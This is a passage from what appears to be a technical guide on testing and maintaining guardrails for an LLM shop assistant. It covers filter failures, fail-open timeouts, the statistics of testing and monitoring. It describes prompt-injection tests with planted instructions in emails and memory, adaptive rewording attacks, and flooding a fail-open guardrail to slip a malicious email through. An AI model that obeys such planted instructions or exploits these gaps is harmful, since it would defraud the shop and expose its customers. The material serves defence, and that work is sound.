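*Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a voice assistant that Rota's team ran to answer questions about vaccination from official public-health sources. The assistant handled "Are vaccines safe?" without trouble. When a caller asked, "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?", Azure's filter returned an error before the model had written anything, so the team's instructions to remain factual made no difference.

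A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter is "conservative by default". A volunteer moderator thought it reacts to the wording of vaccine misinformation, whatever the caller's intention. But the main categories in Microsoft's 2024 documentation are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. None of these obviously fits the question, so a developer reading them could not have predicted this block. The documentation may have changed since then, and Rota's report is one customer's account.

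Material the application retrieves can also trigger a filter. JDA, another customer on the forum, reported in February 2026 that search results set off the violence filter during legitimate professional work. Rewording the agent's instructions helped only partly. If the shop had a help page on first aid for burns, the filter might block every conversation in which the assistant retrieved it.

Customers can adjust some of these filters, but a provider may reserve deeper changes for customers it approves. In a May 2026 thread, *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, Andy Bell wrote that Microsoft had rejected his company's application for modified guardrails. Microsoft gave the reason as "Unmanaged" and said it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer.

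Switching off the filter may not end the refusals either. A Microsoft moderator told Yoshioka in 2025 that a model can still refuse because of its own training. To find the cause, the shop's developers should log the filter's error code separately from the model's own refusals. Microsoft could also include the category and severity of a block in its error messages, so that developers would know which setting to check.

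### Answers that change on the way

Some guardrails alter text instead of blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a masking option that replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME} and {EMAIL}. At the shop, masking a reply might produce "Dear {NAME}", which is embarrassing but easy to notice. Masking an incoming email could do more damage. If a customer asks the shop to contact her sister about a parcel, the assistant would receive {EMAIL} instead of the sister's address and might invent an address.

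It is harder to notice when a guardrail cuts an answer short. Many applications send an answer to the customer in pieces as the model writes it, and a guardrail checks each piece. LangWatch, which supplies a gateway (software that passes requests between an application and its models), documents that a blocked answer ends with the usual closing signal and no error. The customer keeps the pieces already sent. She could receive "You can return the kettle within 30 days" but not the next sentence, a warning to stop using it at once.

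Workarounds can also make silent changes. The volunteer who answered Rota suggested detecting such questions and rewording them before they reached the filter. This might restore the answers, but the model would be answering a question the caller had not asked, and staff who read only the model's input would not know the question had been reworded. If the shop did this, it should log both versions.

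### When the check does not run

A guardrail that times out can either block the request ("fail closed") or let it through unchecked ("fail open"). Suppliers choose different defaults:

- LangWatch fails closed. It waits up to 5 seconds for a check of a whole request or reply and 50 milliseconds for each piece of a streamed answer.
- LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* documentation also describes a guardrail that fails closed unless the customer chooses otherwise.
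- Cloudflare blocks the request if the customer has set at least one category to block. If the customer has only asked it to flag violations, the request proceeds unchecked.
- Microsoft's 2024 documentation says that a request still completes if the filter is down or too slow. The response code indicates success, and only an error message inside the response reveals that nothing filtered the text.
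- OpenAI's Guardrails software lets the request continue. Its documentation calls this "fail-safe" mode, although an engineer might expect that name to mean the opposite.

OpenAI's example of a failed check is an invalid model name. If a developer at the shop mistyped the name, the guardrail would fail on every request and report each time that it had not been triggered, so the logs would look the same as if no customer had ever broken a rule.

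Time limits can also conflict with the choice of guardrail. In the 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 7.9 seconds on average to judge a harmless prompt when it reasoned first. Behind a gateway that waits 5 seconds, most of its verdicts would arrive too late. A default setting that nobody had considered would then determine whether the shop blocked most prompts or let them through unchecked.

Guardrail timeouts are most likely when the system is busiest. The blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that teams often give a guardrail only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it becomes overloaded first. If the guardrail fails open, an attacker could flood the shop with long emails and hide the malicious one among them.

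Long texts cause a related problem. Kuamr and colleagues note that some guardrails can process only about 4,096 tokens, and built a set of long attacks to test this. Llama Guard scored 0.494 on this set, compared with 0.897 on one of the ordinary sets. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.940 to 0.463 even though it can process much longer texts, so truncation isn't the only cause. Cloudflare splits long texts into chunks and checks each separately. This covers the whole text but could miss a violation that depends on two distant passages.

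Some settings do less than their names suggest. API7's gateway applies no guardrails to uploaded files, even when the customer has chosen to fail closed, and its records don't show that the files were skipped. If the shop sent customers' photographs of damaged items that way, no guardrail would check them. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes an older failure setting that one component still reads but does not enforce. When text fails a check, Guardrails AI by default logs the failure and continues.

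### Copies in the logs

Prowler, a security company, found that when Bedrock's guardrails block a message or mask personal details, the original text remains readable in the logs. A customer's card number could therefore be hidden in the reply but visible to everyone with access to the logs. Kong's *Log blocked request and response content* describes an option to record the full text of blocked prompts and replies.

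Developers have a good reason to log the text of blocked messages, because they can't investigate a false block without it. But the log is more sensitive than an ordinary sample of the shop's email. Filters tend to catch messages containing injuries, threats, abuse and personal details, which are the ones customers would least want strangers to read. The log may also survive a customer's request to erase her data, since staff will probably remember the inbox and the order database but forget the guardrail's log and the supplier's copy.

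The log doesn't have to contain the text. API7's monitor mode can record which guardrail would have acted, what it would have done and how many details it would have masked. If the log also included a message number, authorised staff could look up the original email in the inbox.

### Updates by the supplier

Cloudflare's filter currently uses Llama Guard 3, and the company says it may update the underlying model. According to the documentation page *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, Mozilla.ai's software uses the latest version of OpenAI's moderation model by default, but customers can specify a dated version.

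An update that improves detection can easily increase false blocks. The guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) went through six rounds of additional training data and one change of training objective. When it got better at catching harmful requests in disguised spelling, it tended to block more harmless requests written in a similar way, and the reverse also happened. After such an update, customers with unusual spelling would find their harmless requests blocked before the shop noticed the change.

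A supplier's published error rate may not predict the effect on a customer either. The same guard blocked 4.3% of harmless replies on the set used during development and 56.3% on a set the developers had held back.

The way a guardrail handles its own errors can also change. In November 2025, TrueFoundry's *Guardrails overview* stated that guardrail errors did not block requests. By July 2026, TrueFoundry offered three strategies for handling these errors, one of which blocks the request. Choosing a dated version of the model keeps its verdicts from changing unexpectedly, but it delays improvements against new attacks and doesn't cover changes in the surrounding software. The shop still has to retest when it moves to a newer version.

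### Whether blocking is the safe mistake

Amer and colleagues argue that false blocks aren't always safe, because a filter can comply with its policy and still cause harm by withholding a warning or information that someone needs to find a remedy. They present this as a possibility and don't claim to have found a filter that caused such harm. Rota's case comes close, since the assistant failed on the question where a caller needed a correction.

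An email to the shop about a hand scalded by a kettle may be the first sign of a faulty batch, and the shop goes on selling kettles while its filter blocks the email.

The argument for a cautious default is that some harm is irreversible. A leaked address can't be made private again, whereas a customer wrongly denied an answer can write again. Amer and colleagues reply that withholding information can also cause serious harm, so higher stakes are a reason to examine both errors more closely.

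Each side is right about a different kind of guardrail. Blocking a refund usually changes nothing, and staff can pay it the next day, so caution suits R2. When a guardrail blocks information, someone has to act without it, perhaps without knowing that anything is missing. Caution does little harm there only if a person reads the blocked message soon.

A guardrail also has options between blocking everything and blocking nothing. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* reports that guardrails often reduced harm by blocking almost mechanically, when they could have directed the person to safe medical help. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the form of a refusal influenced users' perception of it most, and that users preferred partial compliance. The participants were Americans who played assigned roles and read single, prewritten exchanges, so the finding may not hold for angry customers.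 But immediately telling the customer to unplug the kettle and promising that staff will call her is plainly better than silence.

### An inventory of observed behaviour

To find out what their guardrails do, the shop's developers have to observe them, because the documentation covers only part of the behaviour and may be out of date. They could:

1. Write down every setting, including those they have never touched.
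2. Run a month of old emails through the filter in the mode that only records violations, which AWS calls detect mode.
3. Compare each text before and after the guardrail, to find masked words and missing endings.
4. Disconnect the guardrail service in a test copy of the system, then send an email, and afterwards try a very long email with the service connected.
5. Put an invented card number in a test email and search every log for it.

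Each behaviour they find goes into an inventory, and a named person decides whether to adopt it as a requirement, change it or remove it. If the provider won't allow a change, the shop can send the affected messages to staff, switch provider or accept the residual risk. The shop's first five entries might look like this:

| Observed behaviour | Cause | Decision | What the shop writes down |
|---|---|---|---|
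| The filter blocks emails that describe an injury, and the customer gets no reply | The supplier's violence category at its default threshold | Change | R6: Staff receive every blocked email, and answer reports of injury within one working hour |
| Customers receive replies addressed to {NAME} | Masking that was on by default | Remove | No new requirement, because R1 already limits whose details the assistant can look up |
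| Emails reach the assistant unchecked when the filter takes more than 5 seconds | The gateway's default | Adopt | R7: Emails may proceed unchecked during an outage, but replies wait for a check or a member of staff |
| The filter's log keeps the full text of blocked emails | An option that a developer switched on to fix a bug | Change | R8: The log contains the reason and message number, but no customer text |
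| The filter always uses the supplier's latest model | The default version setting | Change | R9: The shop uses a dated version and retests before replacing it |

R7 is acceptable because the incoming filter only screens for abusive language, which doesn't harm the assistant. R2 and R4 protect the shop's money whether or not the filter is working. If the developers had relied on the filter to stop injected instructions, the head of customer service should have rejected R7.

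Meeting R6 requires changing the software as well as the settings. In Rota's case, the block reached the application as an error and unexpectedly triggered its fallback procedure. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest giving each kind of violation its own named exception, so that the surrounding software can handle each one differently. The shop's software could then put a possible injury at the top of the staff queue and leave an insult for later.

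## Testing deployed guardrails against each requirement

The shop now has written requirements and an inventory of what its guardrails do. Its developers have to test each control against the requirement it implements to learn how often it works. They also need to work out which failure rates the results rule out, because a few hundred successful tests can still be consistent with a higher rate than the requirement allows.

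### One row for each requirement

Suppose a first round of tests produces this table.

| Requirement | Threat | Control | Where it acts | Test | Result | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Disclose only the signed-in customer's orders | A reply contains another customer's address | The look-up tool takes the customer's identity from her session | Between the assistant's software and the order database | Sign in as a test customer and request 50 of her orders and 50 of other people's | All of hers appeared, and none of the others | Lead developer |
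| R2: Staff approve refunds above 100 euros | A lie or an injected instruction brings about a large refund | The refund service holds the request | Before payment | Request 100.00 euros, 100.01 euros, three refunds of 80 euros on one order, and 140 euros with the order records disconnected | Correct except for the last, which the service paid without approval | Head of customer service |
| R3: Give no legal advice | A customer relies on a prediction that she would win in court | A second model judges each draft | Before the reply goes out | Submit 1,000 drafts that contain legal advice and 600 that don't | Missed 80 and wrongly held 6 | Head of customer service |
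| R4: Text in emails and pages cannot authorise a refund | A hidden instruction makes the model request a refund | The customer confirms the refund on her account page | Between the model's request and the refund service | Send 300 emails with planted instructions | No refund without confirmation | |
| R5: Staff can attribute and replay every refund | The log lacks the text that led to a refund | The refund service pays only after it has written the log entry | In the refund service | Replay 50 old refunds from the log | | Lead developer |

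An empty cell counts as a finding, even when the rest of the row looks good. Nobody owns R4, so if the sales team asks the developers to drop the confirmation step for small refunds, nobody has the authority to refuse. R5 has no result because the shop keeps a log but has never tried to reconstruct a refund from it. If a requirement existed only as a prompt rule, its control cell would also have to stay empty.

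R2's row is complete, but it records a failure. The refund service paid 140 euros when it couldn't reach the order records, although it should hold every request in that situation. One attempt was enough to show this because the check is ordinary code and will behave the same way each time. The developers need only a few well-chosen cases for such a control, including amounts at the limit and just above it. Someone should also read the code to confirm that every refund passes through the check. The judge for R3 needs hundreds of cases because its errors are much harder to predict.

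### The whole application or one control

The developers can test the whole application by emailing it and watching what it does, or test one control by sending inputs directly to that control. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, similarly separates output testing from component testing in its starter kit for LLM applications.

R2 needs a test of the guardrail itself. Suppose the model requests a forbidden refund in response to 5% of hostile emails. If the developers send 300 such emails, the refund service receives only about 15 forbidden requests, and the other 285 emails test only the model. Even if no forbidden refund goes through, that result might not hold when the provider changes the model. Sending 300 forbidden requests straight to the refund service would test the guardrail far more thoroughly and take less time.

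Testing a control alone can miss faults in how the application uses it. The judge might recognise legal advice when developers give it both the customer's question and the draft, but miss it in the live software, which sends only the draft. A test of the whole application could reveal this.

Neither kind of test covers conventional security testing, which the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* also leaves to other guides. For example, someone still has to check that a stranger can't bypass the assistant to reach the refund service.

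### Production settings in a safe copy

Tests in production use the real settings, but they can trigger real payments and fill the staff queue. It is safer to test a copy of the system, but the results are little evidence of how production behaves if the copy runs a newer model, uses a stricter threshold or blocks messages that production only records.

A reasonable compromise is to load the production settings into the copy automatically and replace only the payment provider with a dummy. The developers should save the model version, the system prompt and the guardrail settings with each result. They can then repeat the most important tests in production with test accounts. For example, they could request a refund of 101 euros on an order that the shop placed with itself and check whether the request waits for approval.

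Developers sometimes reduce the randomness of the model's output during tests so that they can reproduce a failure. This helps them find a bug, but any failure rate they measure this way applies to a configuration that customers never use.

Developers can also use a copy to check whether a suspicious action would have caused a violation. In their audit of the retailer's marketing agent, Cong and colleagues replayed each flagged action in an isolated environment, where fixed rules checked the event log for a violation. They counted only confirmed violations towards the residual risk they reported.

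### Permitted cases beside forbidden ones

Tests need permitted cases as well as forbidden ones, as we saw with the airline's cancellation rules. Each permitted case should differ from a forbidden one only in the fact that determines whether the action is allowed. For example, a 140-euro refund that a member of staff has approved can be paired with the same refund without approval.

The workflow pairs in *LatentRiskBench* follow this principle. Cong and colleagues also required the correct label to stay the same when they reworded or reordered the earlier steps without changing the relevant facts. The shop can use the same check on its judge. If the judge holds a draft but passes a paraphrase with the same meaning, it is probably reacting to the wording.

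Permitted cases also need variety. Kumar and colleagues combined ordinary questions and programming tasks with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The shop should use both kinds but report the results for each separately. If the judge wrongly holds 1% of ordinary replies and 20% of replies that quote the returns terms, a test with equal numbers of each would give a combined rate of 10.5%, which is far from the rate for either group.

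### How many tests are enough

The failure rate for R4 could be above zero even though 300 tests found no failures. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the developers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

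When there are no failures, a good approximation of the bound is 3 divided by the number of tests. Even a few failures raise it noticeably:

| Failures in 300 tests | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A bound of 1% would be poor evidence on its own for R4, which tolerates no failures. But the developers can also read the code that waits for the customer's confirmation. Nobody can inspect the judge in this way, so the tests have to provide most of the evidence for R3.

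R3 allows at most 1 violation per 1,000 replies sent. If a lawyer checked 3,000 sent replies and found no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.1%. But a judge that meets the requirement would usually fail this test. Under the lenient setting, 8 of about 9,800 sent replies contained legal advice, which is within the limit, but a judge with that error rate would have only a 9% chance of letting through 3,000 replies without a violation.

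The test in the table is more practical because it uses drafts that the developers already know contain legal advice. The judge missed 80 of 1,000, or 8%, and the upper bound on the miss rate is just under 10%. If 1% of all drafts contain legal advice, as the shop estimated earlier, this bound corresponds to just under 1 violation per 1,000 replies sent, so the judge narrowly meets the limit.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 1% estimate. If customers began to ask about their legal rights twice as often, the same judge would let through about 1.6 violations in every 1,000 replies. The test drafts must also resemble the assistant's real drafts. If the developers invented them all quickly, the legal advice in them is probably more obvious than in real replies.

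The judge wrongly held 6 of 600 permitted drafts. The observed rate is 1%, and the upper bound is just under R3's limit of 2%. With 3 errors in 300 drafts, the observed rate would have been the same, but the upper bound would have been 2.6%, which is over the limit.

Published results need the same care. The detection rates of 9% and 96% in Cong and colleagues' study are imprecise because they come from only 100 violations. Their 95% confidence intervals are 5% to 16% and 90% to 98%, so the gap between the two rates is too large to be chance.

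### Repeated runs

If an email causes a failure in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of finding the problem, and ten runs have a 65% chance.

Repeated runs can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the developers run 30 emails ten times each and see no failures in 300 runs. If each email always produced the same result, they would have only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5% instead of 1%. The true bound lies between the two, depending on how much the results vary between runs of the same email. It is usually better to use most of the runs on different emails, and to repeat only those where a failure would be serious.

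Small differences between two guardrails' results may also come from variation between runs. Palumbo and colleagues considered FORGE as secure as a stricter defence because the attack success rates against the two differed by no more than they might between runs of the same system.

To compare two versions of the judge, the developers should give both the same drafts. Suppose the new version catches 12 violations that the old one missed, but misses 2 that the old one caught. McNemar's test, which Cong and colleagues used to compare their two evaluators, uses only these 14 disagreements. If both versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the new version is probably better. Two separate samples of drafts would need to be much larger to show the same difference, since one sample might contain easier drafts.

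### Why attackers break the calculation

A guardrail that fails on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 attempts. This figure assumes that the result of one attempt doesn't depend on the others.

Suppose instead that 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do. The average is still 1%, but a customer who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. A customer who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If he then sends 500 more emails with that wording, the shop should expect 500 failures, although a calculation based on the average would predict 5.

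Attackers base each attempt on the results of earlier ones, and they can share what worked. A test set written in advance isn't adjusted to the guardrail's responses, so defences that do well on fixed test sets tend to do much worse against attackers who adapt. Palumbo and colleagues (2026), citing earlier research, conclude that such attackers can often bypass existing defences against prompt injection.

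R3 partly accounts for this by limiting success to 1 in 20 customers who try up to ten wordings. To test this limit, the developers have to count people instead of emails. If 59 testers each tried up to ten wordings and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be 5%.

The judge would probably fail that test on its own, because it misses 8% of drafts that contain legal advice. If its mistakes were independent, a customer who got the model to write ten such drafts would have a 57% chance of receiving at least one. That chance could fall below 5% only if the model rarely wrote legal advice, even when customers pressed for it. The same judge can therefore meet R3's limit for ordinary customers but miss its limit for persistent ones by a wide margin.

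To test its controls against attackers who know more than R3 assumes, the shop could tell independent specialists exactly how the controls work and give them a fixed number of days to defeat them. The report should state how much time and information the specialists had. If they find nothing in five days, the shop learns something about the effort an attack requires, but it can't turn that into a failure rate. The shop should also keep some test cases from the people who adjust the judge, so that good results don't just reflect practice on the same cases.

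These concerns apply less to R2, because the refund service checks only the amount and the approval.

### A few attackers among many customers

A guardrail's error rates don't show how many honest customers it affects, because that depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a larger shop handles 50,000 conversations a month, of which 0.2% are hostile. Its filter catches 90% of the hostile conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones.

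| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile conversations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest conversations | 499 | 49,401 | 49,900 |
| All conversations | 589 | 49,411 | 50,000 |

The filter stops 90 attacks and misses 10, but it also blocks 499 honest customers, who make up about 85% of the people it blocks. At three minutes each, reviewing the blocked conversations would take staff more than 29 hours a month.

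Test results could easily make a filter's blocks look more accurate than they are in production. If the developers tested the filter on 500 hostile and 500 honest conversations, it would block 450 of the hostile ones and 5 of the honest ones, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. In production, only 15% are, because the proportion of hostile conversations drops from half to 1 in 500, even though the filter is just as good at telling them apart.

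Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The filter is right for 49,491 of the 50,000 conversations, or 99.0%, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right for 99.8%.

Reducing false blocks shortens the queue most. If the filter caught 99% of attacks instead of 90%, honest customers would still make up 83% of the people it blocked. If it wrongly blocked 0.1% of honest conversations instead of 1%, the queue would contain 90 attacks and about 50 honest customers. The damage from missed attacks determines which improvement matters more to the shop, so a report should give both error rates and the expected monthly numbers.

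### Who labels the borderline cases

Code can check whether a refund exceeded 100 euros, but for R3 a person has to decide whether each test draft contains legal advice. The developers shouldn't do this alone, because they have an interest in a good result. A lawyer and someone from customer service could each label the drafts without seeing the other's labels.

The two labellers then need to report how often they agreed. A simple percentage can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose they both label the same 500 drafts, each marks 50 as legal advice, and their labels match on 460, or 92%. They agree on only 30 of the 70 drafts that either of them marked, so their labels are much less certain for possible violations than 92% suggests.

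Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Two people who each marked a random 10% of drafts would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators in Cong and colleagues' study reached 0.90, partly because the policies made most violations clear once someone knew the facts.

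The labellers should discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label, but the shop should report the kappa from before the discussion. Low agreement often means the requirement is vague. If the lawyer counts "you may be entitled to a repair" as legal advice and her colleague thinks it only repeats the returns terms, the shop needs to clarify R3 before it adjusts the judge.

Unresolved labels also limit how precisely anyone can measure the judge. If 10 of the 1,000 violating drafts were still disputed and the judge had passed all of them, it would have missed 70 to 80 violations, depending on how the lawyer ruled. The report should give both numbers.

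### Models that grade the tests

People can't label every result when tests run daily, so teams often use a language model as a grader. They should do so only where ordinary code can't grade the result. The refund service's log records whether the money went out, so code can grade the tests for R2 and R4.

The grader makes mistakes of its own. Kuamr and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which language models that moderated real content caught as few as 43.1% of violations. Cong and colleagues gave five models the same evidence and compared their verdicts on paired workflows:

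| Grader | Violations detected | Permitted actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the most violations, but it also wrongly flagged 18% of the permitted actions, three times as many as GPT-4o-mini. Choosing a grader only by how many violations it detects would therefore make the guardrail under test look worse than it is. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human majority had a kappa of 0.88, and 0.83 on the violations that depend on earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini tended to be too strict on the simpler cases.

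Even a grader this good can't measure a very rare failure on its own. Suppose the shop grades 10,000 sent replies, of which 10 contain legal advice, and its grader has GPT-4o-mini's error rates. The grader would flag about 10 real violations and about 599 permitted replies, so the apparent violation rate would be 6.1% when the true rate is 0.1%.

The developers could correct the figure arithmetically:

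True rate = (apparent rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

With a false-flag rate of 6%, the corrected violation rate is (0.0609 − 0.06) ÷ (0.96 − 0.06) = 0.1%. But if the developers had estimated the false-flag rate at 5%, they would get 1.2%, twelve times too high. The correction is much too sensitive to such errors when the failure is this rare. It is better for a person to read all the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest, which may reveal violations that the grader missed.

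The grader should also differ from the guardrail. If the model that checks drafts for R3 also graded the test with similar instructions, it would probably accept the drafts it had wrongly passed the first time, and the guardrail would appear to have missed almost nothing.

### Audits of written policies

Many organisations check their security by reviewing documents, and language models can now help with this. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, compared the written policies of two organisations with 1,007 controls from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Their system, PACE, searches the policies for relevant passages and decides whether they cover each control fully, partly or not at all. If coverage is incomplete, it lists what is missing and recommends additions. (Coverage here concerns documents, whereas Palumbo and colleagues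 use the word for whether each requirement has a formal rule.)

Two security researchers independently labelled all the controls, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.71 for the two organisations. They then settled their disagreements, most of which were about whether a control was fully or partially covered. By their final labels, the policies fully covered only 11% of the controls at one organisation and 13% at the other.

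PACE matched the final labels for 90.7% of the controls at the first organisation and 84.9% at the second, with F1 scores of 88.5 and 82.3. When the same model received the policies without a search step, it matched only 54.6% and 51.8%, not much better than labelling every control "not covered", which would have been right for 47.3% and 43.7%. The choice of model also mattered, since none of the four small models that the researchers ran locally matched more than 52% at the first organisation or 71% at the second. Other organisations should therefore check such a tool on their own policies before they rely on it.

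These figures measure how well PACE judges documentation. Saha and Shukla point out that a policy can adequately describe a control that nobody has implemented effectively, and that a working control may be missing from the documents. At the shop, a document audit would probably mark R2 as fully covered, because the policy names the limit, the approver, the evidence and the owner. The audit would not reveal that the refund service paid 140 euros when it lost its connection to the order records.

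A document audit can still find some of the empty cells. PACE often identified undefined responsibilities and missing review requirements, and it might well have flagged that R4 has no owner. Experts rated the gaps it identified at 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5 for correctness, but found its recommendations less useful, at 3.7 and 3.5. The shop could use such a tool to check the requirements and owners in its table, but would still have to run tests to fill in the results.

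### What OWASP asks teams to test

OWASP (2025) published the first version of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. The guide offers repeatable test cases for a system's application, model, infrastructure and data layers. It covers bias, false statements and excessive agency as well as security. The first three application tests (AITG-APP-01 to 03) cover prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. The shop could use the second as a starting point for testing R4 and the third for R1.

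OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists requirements for a secure system, which a team can test using the methods in the guide. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP intends each one to be testable. One is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An accompanying wiki describes the threat behind each requirement, how to check it and what evidence to collect. A team can copy much of this into its own table.

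The standard has three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems that serve customers or process personal data, such as the shop's assistant. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems that need strong protection against sophisticated attacks.

Some of the requirements closely match the shop's own. Beard writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the chapter on agents calls for human approval of high-impact actions, authorisation at run time, isolation of tools and a way to shut the agent down. (Beard works for LRQA, which sells security assessments.) Human approval corresponds to R2, and run-time authorisation could support R1 and R4. The standard also calls for screening MCP tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they reach the model.

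A March 2026 draft of OWASP's *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* chapter required teams to keep their safety tests under version control and run them whenever the model changes. At Level 2, an automated evaluator also had to measure the rate of harmful content and report any increase beyond a defined threshold. Teams would have to choose that threshold and check the evaluator's errors before trusting its measurements.

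The standard can't replace the shop's tests for R3 because a general catalogue doesn't define what counts as legal advice in an email about a kettle. The draft's preface also excluded controls that serve only business objectives, so the shop will probably have to set its own limits on false blocks.

OWASP suggests citing particular requirements when evaluating suppliers. The shop could ask its filter supplier which requirements the filter meets, and in which version of the standard. It should also ask how the supplier checked. In the draft, OWASP accepted testing, inspection or audit as proof of conformance, so a supplier might show that it meets a requirement with documents alone, without measuring how often the filter fails.

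## Keeping threat model, requirements and guardrails in agreement after release

Suppose the shop's developers have fixed the faults their tests found, and the assistant now answers real customers. The test results apply only to the version they tested, with the tools, help pages and settings it had at the time. Developers, staff and suppliers will soon change all of these, so the shop needs to know which results each change makes out of date.

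### Events that reopen the threat model

Repeating every test after every change would take too much work, and the developers would soon stop doing it. It is more realistic to agree in advance what to recheck after each kind of event.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Requirements to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The list of things a misled model can cause | R1, R2, R4 and R5, and any new requirement for the tool |
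| New data source | The list of people who can write text that the model reads | R1, R3 and R4 |
| New version of the assistant's model | Everything that depends on the model's judgement | R3 and all prompt rules in full, with a short check of R1, R2, R4 and R5 |
| New guardrail version or setting | Both error rates, and what happens in an outage | R3 if the judge changed, or R6 to R9 if the rented filter changed |
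| New user group, such as trade customers who share an account | Who counts as the signed-in customer, and which languages the tests covered | R1, R3, R4 and R6 |
| Incident | The assumption that turned out to be wrong | The requirement that failed, and every other one that relies on the same control |

The checks for R1 and R2 are ordinary code, so the developers can rerun their tests automatically after every change. R3 takes more work. The developers can test a new version of the judge on the same 1,600 labelled drafts as the old one. But if the assistant's own model changes, its replies will change too, and a lawyer will have to label a new sample.

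Some changes never appear on anyone's list of events. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty data pipeline that refreshes a legal assistant's document index with outdated case law. The assistant starts citing superseded rulings even though nobody decided to change anything. The shop can catch many such changes by saving a list of tools, folders, model versions and settings with each set of test results, and having software compare that list with the live system every night. It should also review the threat model every few months, because customers can start asking about different things while every setting stays the same.

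### A tool that changes delivery addresses

Customers often ask the shop to send a parcel somewhere else, so the developers plan a tool that lets the assistant change the delivery address on an order. Until now the assistant could only read the order database. The diagram therefore needs a new arrow, from the assistant's software back to that database, and the developers ask what could go wrong along it:

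- A stranger who has taken over a customer's mailbox diverts a 400-euro coffee machine. R2 doesn't stop him, because he never asks for a refund.
- A customer redirects her parcel to a friend, says it never arrived, and gets her money back as well.
- A customer mentions her sister's address for some other reason, and the model changes the order.

The new tool could also weaken the check that order notifications go only to the verified contact on the order. If the tool's account can edit the whole order record, a customer's email can lead the model to change the verified contact, and the check will then approve whatever address the model wrote. The developers should let the account change only the delivery address, and only on orders that have not left the warehouse.

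They add a requirement, R10, that the order service may change an address only after the signed-in customer has seen the old and new addresses on her account page and confirmed the change. They also extend R2 to require that staff approve any refund for a parcel that went missing after an address change.

The confirmation also records what the customer authorised. Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, argues in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (2026) that people usually authorise an agent's goal and not its individual actions, and that no run-time control can later reconstruct an authorisation nobody recorded. A customer who writes "please make sure I get it before Friday" has authorised a goal. Without the confirmation, the log would not show whether she had agreed to delivery at her office.

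The retest follows the table's row for a new tool. For R1, the developers try to change the addresses on 50 other people's orders. For R2, they change an address and then report the parcel missing. For R4, they again send 300 emails with planted instructions, this time asking for a diverted parcel. For R5, they check that they can replay refunds that followed an address change. R3 and R6 to R9 can wait, because the replies and the filter have not changed.

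Suppose an address changes only after the customer confirms it, but the model proposes a wrong change for 12 of 300 honest emails that mention a second address, or 4%. If 500 such emails arrive each month, the model will propose about 20 wrong changes. If one customer in ten confirms without reading, about two parcels a month will go to the wrong place. Somebody has to decide whether the shop can accept that.

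### Signals worth logging

Tests before release can cover only the attacks and accidents that somebody thought of. Zhang and colleagues therefore want companies to treat failures as a normal part of operation and to monitor the whole application for them, as security teams monitor laptops and servers for intrusions. They argue that red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) happens only occasionally, and that a guardrail checks only its own part of the workflow. NIST also advises companies to prepare to recover quickly, because some attacks will succeed.

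Their paper goes through 14 categories of threat and proposes signals to log for each. The shop might begin with these:

| Signal | What it could reveal at the shop | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and fingerprint of each retrieved help page | Somebody edited a page just before the answers went wrong | R4 |
| Unexpected fields or very long text in a tool's result | An instruction in a gift message | R4 |
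| Each change to the assistant's memory, and its author | A planted note that a customer never has to return goods | R4 |
| Important actions with no recorded approval | A route around the refund service or the account page | R2, R10 |
| Time between an action and its reversal | Staff keep undoing address changes | R10 |
| Near-copies of a request that a guardrail has already refused | A customer trying one wording after another | R3 |
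| Number of tool calls per email | One email that sets off hundreds of look-ups | |

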